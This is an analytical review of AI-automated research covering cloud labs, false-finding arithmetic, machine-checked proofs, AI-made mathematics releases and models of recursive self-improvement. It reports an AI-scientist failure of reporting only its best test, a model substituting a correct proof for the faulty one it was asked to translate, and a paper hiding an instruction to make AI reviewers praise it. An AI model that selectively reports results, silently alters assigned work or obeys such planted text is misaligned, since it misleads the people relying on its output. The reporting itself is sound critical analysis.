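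A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers control remotely through software. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the largest published trial of a language model directing one. The researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a Boston laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid extracted from cells instead of in living cells.

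GPT-5 designed plates of small test reactions, with each plate holding four copies of 78 different mixtures. A program rejected designs the laboratory could not perform. Robots then mixed and incubated the reactions and measured how much fluorescent test protein each one had produced. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notebook entries with new hypotheses, and designed the next round.

The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures over six rounds, and the whole project tested about 36,000. The cheapest recipe produced protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published result. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

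Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that controlled the robots. When the first results varied too much, they reformulated liquids that were hard to dispense accurately. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and after the third round they improved the cell extract and the DNA. From the fourth round on, GPT-5 also had internet access and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat.

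Performance jumped in the fourth round, but so many things had changed that nobody can say how much of the gain came from GPT-5's reasoning. Finding out would require giving a conventional Bayesian optimiser the same materials and number of trials. The best recipes may also be specific to the test protein. When the team tried one of them on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected six and a second test nine.

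A group in Toronto is trying to automate the engineering that Ginkgo's staff did by hand. In Bai, Zhao and colleagues' *Self-Building Labs*, agents develop new robot skills and workflows and test them in simulation before a human-approved physical trial. The group demonstrated this with a complete experiment with 96 reaction wells and 19 robotic stages. If the approach works more widely, a laboratory could take on new kinds of experiment without waiting for a specialist to program each one.

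### Why faster planning has limited effects

Suppose an experiment takes 48 hours and planning the next one takes 8, so a full round takes 56 hours. If AI made planning instant, a round would still take 48 hours, and the laboratory could complete only about 17% more rounds in the same time (56/48 ≈ 1.17).

The gain is much larger when experiments are short. PoLARIS averaged one every six minutes. If a person had taken half an hour to choose each recipe, the same 120 experiments would have taken 72 hours instead of 12.

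Running more experiments in parallel adds trials to each round but doesn't shorten the round. Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day, each lasting up to five days, so it could start several thousand more before the first results arrived. Parallel trials are very useful for comparing known options, but they help less when each question depends on the previous answer.

Planning experiments better can save more time than planning them faster. With an acceleration factor of 6, a search that would have needed 60 experiments needs only 10, and if the experiments have to run one after another, the physical work also takes a sixth of the time. Torresi and Friederich suggest saving more time by taking measurements partway through an experiment and using them to decide whether to continue. In their simulations, this usually found better solutions sooner than always waiting for the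 final measurement.

Shortening the physical step itself can reduce the quality of the results. A-Lab heated its samples for only four hours, and many of them contained unwanted by-products. Szymanski and colleagues obtained two more targets by regrinding failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, which A-Lab's algorithm could not do.

Work other than the reaction can take up most of the time, though. In the GPT-5 trial, incubation usually took about 20 hours, so six rounds would take five days if every plate in a round ran at once, but the project took six months. Some of that time went on buying ingredients and fixing the liquids and the extract. Repeated adjustments also take up rounds, because automated biology rarely works at the first attempt, as *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) notes. A laboratory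 like this could become several times faster before the reaction time limited it.

Clinical trials are much closer to the physical limit. If a trial takes three months to plan and follows patients for two years, instant planning allows only 12.5% more trials in sequence (27/24 = 1.125). Recruiting at more hospitals can fill the trial sooner, and more patients can reveal smaller effects, but measuring two-year survival still takes two years. Some trials end after a fixed number of deaths or relapses, so enrolling more patients makes them end sooner, but a side effect that first appears in the third year can't be detected until patients have been followed that long.

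AI could still speed up medicine by choosing better drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail. Doctors can also get results sooner by using an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, in place of a later outcome, but a drug may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-5 Pro interpreted data on immune cells within minutes and noticed things specialists had missed. It also proposed several further experiments, which the researchers still had to perform before they could publish.

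### Accidents and dangerous mistakes

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command to a laboratory can break equipment or hurt someone, unlike a wrong sentence in a report, which can be corrected later. The risk is greater when nobody is there to notice a leak or a strange smell. Robots in most self-driving laboratories handle objects without detecting and correcting errors as they happen, according to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*. Graduate students now repair some of these systems remotely (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*), which works for a stuck robot arm but would not help much with a fire.

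The most dependable protection is to keep hazardous materials out of laboratories that run unattended. Where that isn't possible, a laboratory needs sensors and automatic shut-offs that work even if the AI gives the wrong command. A-Lab handled its samples in open air, so it attempted only compounds that should not react with air or moisture. Its equipment also ran on a network isolated from the internet, with a single control computer connected to the outside, which made it harder for an intruder to reach the furnaces.

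A laboratory can also make something dangerous by mistake. GPT-5's errors in the Ginkgo trial were harmless, but they show how this could happen. Two of its 480 plate designs had fundamental flaws that the checking program missed. In one, GPT-5 overrode a required volume, and the reactions were too large. In the other, it converted units incorrectly, and the wells contained only two sugars. An error rate below 1% is excellent for cheap reactions in tiny wells, but it would be far too high in a laboratory where one wrong quantity could injure someone.

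Errors aside, a search can lead somewhere dangerous because its goal leaves safety out. Expected improvement gives the same score to a harmless mixture and a toxic one if the model predicts the same yield for both. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sets out a broader rule, which picks the experiment a with the highest value of

E[U(y, a)] + η I(a) − λ Cost(a) − κ Risk(a)

Here U is the usefulness of the result y, and I is how much the experiment should teach about the unknown quantity. The weights η, λ and κ set how much learning, cost and risk count. This is an improvement, but it only penalizes risk, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. It also covers only risks that somebody has thought to estimate. For serious hazards, a fixed prohibition is safer than a penalty.

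### Misuse and the evidence on novices

A customer could also use a cloud laboratory to cause harm on purpose. Making a dangerous biological agent takes practical skill as well as information, so it matters how far AI can make up for a lack of skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that modelled parts of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters off.

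The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2% did (4 of 77), compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone (5 of 76), a difference far too small to show an effect either way. People with language models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped at all.

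The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a physical technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

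*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that a lack of practical skill was part of what held people back there.

Automated laboratories are meant to remove that obstacle by having robots do the handling. The trial therefore cannot show how much a language model would help someone with access to one, and Hong and colleagues caution against applying their results to AI tools that automate laboratory work. Their participants also received a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, so the trial doesn't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. It gives no direct evidence about the stronger models of 2026 either.

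A cloud laboratory is still not easy to misuse, because the company that owns it can refuse customers, keep records and limit what the machines do. In Ginkgo's experiments, GPT-5 could use only approved ingredients in permitted amounts, and people decided which of its suggested additions to buy. Ginkgo set these limits to keep the experiments workable, but similar limits can also block dangerous work.

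Screening orders would add another barrier. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA already check who their customers are and compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. A cloud laboratory could also check its customers, compare the requested materials and likely products with lists of controlled substances, and have a specialist review anything unusual before the robots start.

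Checking orders against lists of known hazards will miss any hazard that nobody has recorded, and a customer could split a project among several companies so that none of them sees all of it. Screening is harder when AI agents place the orders, because a customer may be who they claim to be and still not know what their agent has requested. For sensitive work, the laboratory should therefore require a named person to approve both the experiment and the account that pays for it.

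## Checking and understanding results produced by machines

Automation speeds up producing results more than it speeds up checking them. A-Lab made its powders in 17 days, but in 2026 its developers were still correcting their account of what it had made. Software can also do some of the checking, but it is far better at checking mathematical proofs than at checking anything that depends on experiments or on judging whether a result matters.

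### How cheap testing multiplies false findings

A statistical test can miss an effect that exists or report one that doesn't. Its power is the chance that it detects a real effect, and its false-positive rate is the chance that it reports an effect when there is none. Typical targets are 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If a fraction π of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, the fraction of their positive findings that are true is

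0.8π / (0.8π + 0.05(1 − π))

Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses and 10% of them are true. The tests detect 80 of the 100 true ones, and 45 of the 900 false ones pass by chance. That gives 125 findings, of which 64% are true.

Now suppose AI makes testing so cheap that the field tests 10,000 hypotheses, including many long shots that nobody would have paid to test before, so only 2% are true. The tests detect 160 of the 200 true ones, but 490 of the 9,800 false ones also pass. The field has made twice as many real discoveries as before, but only about 25% of its 650 findings are true.

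| | 1,000 hypotheses, 10% true | 10,000 hypotheses, 2% true | The 10,000, after one replication of every finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| True findings | 80 | 160 | 128 |
| False findings | 45 | 490 | about 25 |
| Share of findings that are true | 64% | 25% | 84% |

The fall comes from testing unlikely hypotheses rather than from testing so many. If 10% of the 10,000 hypotheses had been true, 64% of the findings would still have been true. A system with good judgement about what to test would therefore do much less damage than one that tests everything it can think of, but today's agents are weakest at judgement.

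Replication helps a great deal. If other researchers independently repeat all 650 experiments with the same power and false-positive rate, 84% of the findings that survive are true. However, 32 true findings are lost because the second round also misses a fifth of the real effects.

The main alternative is a stricter test. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the original 10,000 studies would produce 160 true findings and 49 false ones, so 77% would be true. But each study would need about 70% more data to keep its power at 80%. That is as much extra work as running 7,000 more studies, and much more than repeating only the positive results.

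All of this assumes that the false-positive rate really is 5%. An agent that runs five independent tests of a false hypothesis and reports only the best one has a 23% chance of a false finding. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) calls this post-hoc selection bias, one of four faults its tests found in AI-scientist systems. The systems also chose unsuitable benchmarks, misused metrics, and let information from the test set leak into training, which made a method look better than it was. A reader of the finished paper could easily miss all four faults. To catch them, a reviewer needs the code and a record of every experiment, including those the system discarded.

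### Effects on scientists and journals

Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI even if it makes their field harder to follow. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compared natural scientists who used AI in their research with those who didn't. On average, the AI users published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. The study could not fully establish that AI caused these differences, and ambitious scientists with large teams may adopt new tools sooner.

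The same study found that the focus of science as a whole narrowed, with more overlap in what scientists paid attention to. Some overlap is useful because it leads people to replicate and extend each other's work, but it also leaves fewer people exploring questions with little existing data.

Language models have also made it harder to judge a paper quickly. According to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), they speed up writing, help people whose first language isn't English, and lead authors to a wider range of earlier work. But sophisticated language, which used to be a rough sign of quality, is becoming an unreliable one. Editors who relied on it must now examine the methods closely, just as the number of manuscripts is rising.

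Readers also used to take for granted that a paper's references were real. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University used AI to audit nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 from the first weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports. In November a publisher retracted an editorial by three editors of an education journal, in which at least nine of the 31 references were inaccurate or fictitious. This problem should be fairly easy to solve, because software can look up every reference before publication.

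Many publishers, including Springer, Wiley and *Science*, do not accept a language model as an author, because nobody can hold it accountable for what it writes. The human author takes responsibility for the text and must check its facts and citations. The rule is sensible, but it assumes that the author has time to do this. Someone whose agents write a paper every day can sign every paper without having checked it well enough to vouch for it. Fully automated research has no human author to check the papers or take responsibility for them.

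### Letting machines check machines

Automated review is an obvious response to a flood of papers, but programs such as The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer are still too lenient to replace people, and authors can try to manipulate them. Retraction Watch describes a paper with a hidden instruction for any AI model reading it to give it "a balanced but ultimately good review". The instruction was in one of the figures, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. Nick Brown, who investigates suspect papers, found it in a preprint, and the journal's publisher has since retracted the paper.

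A journal could remove hidden text before its software reads a paper. It would have more trouble stopping authors from running the same kind of reviewing software themselves and having an agent rewrite a weak paper until it passes.

AI agents could also carry out replications, at least where the experiment is a program. Running the original code again would reproduce any mistake in it, so the replicating agent should write its own code and, if possible, use new data. It may still make the same mistake as the original agent if both use the same model. This is an example of correlated failure, in which many agents err in the same way because they share a model, data or instructions.

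Replication can lose much of its benefit when the original and replicating agents share a flaw, such as a corrupted dataset. Suppose that such a flaw caused 100 of the 490 false findings. All 100 pass replication, along with about 20 of the other 390, so only 52% of the findings that pass are true, instead of 84%. Using a different model and fresh data for the replication is therefore worth some extra expense. Laboratory findings still need a second physical experiment, which may take as long as the first.

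Shared models can also limit which ideas anyone tests. *auto-psych* (2026), which presents a system of agents that propose and test psychological theories, warns that scientists who consider only the agents' theories could overlook good ones that the agents find improbable. Replication cannot correct this, because it only repeats experiments that have already been run.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

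Mathematics has a much stronger kind of automated check, called formal verification. A person or an AI writes a proof in a language such as Lean, in steps small enough for a computer to check each one against the rules of logic. The check is equally strict however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

Writing a formal proof used to be very slow, but AI made it much faster in 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code. By November they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. It found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's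 work, although they had found many errors in Meta's attempt earlier that year to formalise 26 textbooks.

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Readers must still check that nobody has added an extra axiom or used "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. They must also check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

For example, suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If they carelessly define "prime" to cover every odd number, the proof becomes trivial, because every even number is 1 plus another odd number (100 is 1 plus 99). Lean would accept this proof because it is correct under that definition, but it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

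A human-readable paper may also contain a different argument from the formal proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof to translate into Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, although the original expression is 1. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. The successful check therefore did not show that the original argument was valid.

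Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a far more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. It published a long paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest formal version requires five, so the formal result is weaker. Another estimate, on pressure, has a different bound in Lean and is proved by a different argument.

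Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn its methods can't assume that Lean has checked each step, so the paper still needs ordinary review.

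Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. They rank this task as harder than determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do in general. This limit applies to handling every possible case, so translation could still work on most real papers.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. On average, each result took the equivalent of three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Many of the papers run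 to more than 100 pages, so paying a specialist to read one properly could easily cost more than generating it.

At release, 127 of the 372 problems (34%) came with formal proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Four days later, Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%, perhaps because they counted differently or OpenAI had added more proofs. They noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

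How much work this confirmation takes depends on the problem. One of the most striking results concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It rules out zeros in a region where mathematicians could previously exclude them only from a thin, narrowing sliver. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, so there is little room for a mistake. A statement that depended on dozens of new definitions would be much harder to check.

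The results without formal proofs are less secure. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also revised fourteen more. Other errors could spread the same way, because some of the most important papers rely on others in the release. One such paper tackles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses two other new results that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

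Experts have disagreed about the correctness and value of the results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era.

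Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He considered seven of them notable, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The sample is small and specialised, but it suggests that the headline number overstates the release's contribution to mathematics. A formal proof in Lean does not establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

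OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and has not said which ones the model failed to solve. This omission matters less for a formally verified proof than it would for a statistical finding, because a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed. But it matters a lot for the unverified papers, because if the model wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the problems, about 40 of the published results would be wrong unless a formal check caught them. A list of failures would also give outsiders a better idea of what the model can do.

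Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. The company did this in August, when it published ten results, all with Lean proofs (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Waiting for verification would have delayed more than half of the October results, but it would have spared mathematicians from studying proofs that OpenAI later withdrew.

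Later in October OpenAI was much more cautious with a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It withheld the text while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This should prevent another hasty withdrawal, but it also leaves five people doing work that thousands could share.

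### Results that nobody understands

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Even when results are correct and important, someone who can get a reliable answer on demand may mistake this for knowing why the answer is right. Understanding why matters when conditions change, because it lets a person tell which assumptions the result depends on and whether it still applies.

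Many of the October manuscripts would be hard for anyone to learn from. A senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies use open problems to test new models, and that this could shut down lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 mathematicians have signed the letter.

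Defenders can reply that science already relies on results that very few people can check. Quanta Magazine notes that the classification of finite simple groups was a central result of modern mathematics long before Axiom formalised it, even though no human had fully understood it. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument eventually filled more than 500 pages, and formal verification confirmed it only in November 2026. Most scientists also use instruments and software they couldn't build or repair.

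This is a good answer to the worry about trust. The errors that Axiom's check found in the classification were all minor, which suggests that the old system worked well. The same answer is weaker against the worry about understanding. No single person understood the whole classification, but somebody had written each of its papers and could explain that part to a colleague. Perhaps nobody can do this for a proof that a model wrote in three hours.

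A model might explain its own proof, and clearer papers may be easier to produce than new theorems. OpenAI has also promised to fund conferences where mathematicians can make sense of the results. But people still need enough expertise to recognise a bad explanation. *auto-psych* warns that automating science takes away the work that trains young scientists, which could leave fewer people qualified to judge the machines' output. It could take years to notice this loss, because the current experts learned their field before the machines arrived.

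People who cannot use a model cannot ask it about a proof, so they have to work out the reasoning from the text alone. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release recommended that AI companies not test advanced problems on internal models. The group feared a two-tier field in which the companies get ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

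Some uses of a result require more understanding than others. An engineer can safely use a faster algorithm if tests and a formal proof show that it works. A mathematician who wants to build a theory on a result needs to know why it is true, and a doctor needs to know when a treatment might stop working.

### The enzyme dispute and credit for a discovery

Scientists care a great deal about who did what, because they get jobs, grants and prizes for being the first to discover something. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system, and a dispute began within days. About 950 agents had searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, looking for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for it and picked 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery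 of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

One agent noticed a series of short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The series lay beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement looks like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. Anthropic named the system ART but doesn't yet know what it does. Other scientists had not reviewed the results at the time of the announcement.

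Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years without publishing their work. He told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. His group had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. He was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

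Both sides could be right. Credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, and Anthropic has a good claim to it if nobody had already described the system in public. Mestre's group may still have found the system earlier.

Anthropic also claimed that its scientists had given Claude "only high-level direction". Outsiders can't tell from publication dates whether Claude reached the result independently, because an earlier finding could have influenced it through its training data or instructions. They would need the training records and the exact prompts, but Anthropic's report didn't include the prompts. There is no public evidence that Claude learned of the system from Mestre's group. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system, which makes it more plausible that several groups were exploring the same area.

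Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, similarly accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this. A company that holds researchers' conversations and competes with them for discoveries will attract this suspicion even when it has done nothing wrong. To clear itself, it would have to let an independent auditor search its training data and access logs for the disputed work.

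The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), observed that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He fears that researchers will respond by no longer sharing promising directions, reversing a centuries-old tradition of open science. Less sharing would also make results harder to check, since outsiders often find mistakes by comparing a claim with their own unfinished work.

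## How much faster discovery and growth could become

People still check most of what automated research produces, and any step that stays at human speed limits the speed of the whole process. Economists who expect modest gains from AI cite bottlenecks like this one. Those who expect enormous gains cite a feedback loop in which AI can help build better AI, which then does more research. Each argument can be written as a short equation, and in 2026 researchers began to put real measurements into both.

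### How slow steps limit the whole

Take a job that used to require 100 hours. AI takes over 80 of those hours and works ten times as fast, so they shrink to 8. People still need 20 hours for the rest. The job now takes 28 hours, which makes it 3.6 times as fast as before. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

where s is the share of the work that AI takes over and k is how many times faster AI does it. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With s at 0.8, even an infinitely fast AI leaves 20 hours of human work, so no value of k gives a speed-up of more than 5.

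| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Whether AI is 10 or 100 times as fast as people matters little when 50% of the work is automated, but matters a great deal when 99% is. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few per cent of the work, so a process can look disappointingly slow until shortly before it becomes very fast.

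The formula assumes a fixed amount of work, but in practice the amount is rarely fixed. A researcher who can run an analysis in a minute may run fifty and get a better answer rather than finish sooner. An organisation can also put more people on the slow steps, if it can find the people and the steps can run in parallel.

### Weak links in the economy

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out how bottlenecks could restrain growth from AI, and in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) have tried to quantify this. In their model, output depends on many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, just as a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs nurses. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is a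 "weak link", and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

If AI makes tasks that account for a share s of costs infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and this is the same ceiling as in the speed-up formula. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives smaller gains. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output. Infinitely productive cognitive work, worth a third of GDP, would add a little under 20%. These results are very sensitive to σ. Infinitely productive cognitive work would add 50% to output with a σ of 0.5, and more than triple it with a σ of 0.75.

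These figures probably understate the gain because they hold the output of every other task fixed, as if the programmers and accountants whom AI replaces produced nothing afterwards. If some of them became nurses or electricians, output in those scarce tasks would grow too.

Jones and Tonetti also studied how past automation raised productivity. Machines have improved much faster than people, so most of the benefit came from handing more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost about 87% of their later productivity growth. This estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms automated and when, a method Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

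### What happened when programmers got faster

Software development is a good place to look for weak links, because AI already writes much of the code and each step leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools came in three generations, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone on a task.

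| Output per developer | Increase after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a usable product. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it, even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti use. They also found that the number of new apps had grown across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Perhaps the extra apps were poor, or customers had not found them yet.

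The data come mostly from public projects and leave out software that companies write for their own use. Counting releases also misses any improvement in the releases themselves. Even so, the gap between 180% and 30% is too wide to dismiss as measurement error.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3 by April 2026. The paper attributes a rise of about 46% to the AI tools, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the company. The median request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller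 pieces.

The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company coped by having AI do more of the checking. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Much of the remaining human review was approval without comment.

Moving a check to AI removes it as a bottleneck, but the gain is real only if AI catches what people used to catch. The firm did not reverse faulty changes more often, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain later. The firm also gave its developers unlimited use of the tools, so other companies should probably expect smaller gains. The gain on its older code was only about 12%, which He and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

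### When research speeds up research

So far AI's abilities have been a given, but research can raise them, and this is where the argument for very fast progress begins. Growth economists describe discovery with an ideas production function:

g = θ S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, S is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, while a lower value means researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

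With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down because A rises and S does not. Suppose instead that AI does the research and that research effort rises in proportion to A, since better technology provides more and better AI researchers. Replacing S with A makes g proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of technology takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

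| λ, when β = 0.5 | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 13.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 7.5 years |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

Just above the threshold, the acceleration is mild at first. At a λ of 0.6, a roughly thousandfold improvement takes 7.5 years instead of 10. If the exponents never changed, technology would become infinite after about 15 years. Shortages of energy, chips or undiscovered ideas, which the equation leaves out, would prevent this.

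### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues looked for the effect of β in industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady progress had required ever more research. Keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

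Jones and Tonetti use this work to set λ to 1 and β to 3 for the economy as a whole. Each time technology doubles, research effort must then grow eightfold (2³) to keep technology growing at the same rate. If effort rose only in proportion to technology, each doubling would take four times as long as the last. With these values, a feedback loop through general technology would die out very quickly.

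AI research has had better returns so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year, which means algorithms become three times as efficient. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of λ to β is about 1, compared with a third for the economy as a whole.

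Effort may not rise in proportion to A, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the ratio λ/β, the extra research effort from a more capable model, and the extra capability from more efficient algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, progress keeps speeding up even without more human researchers or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

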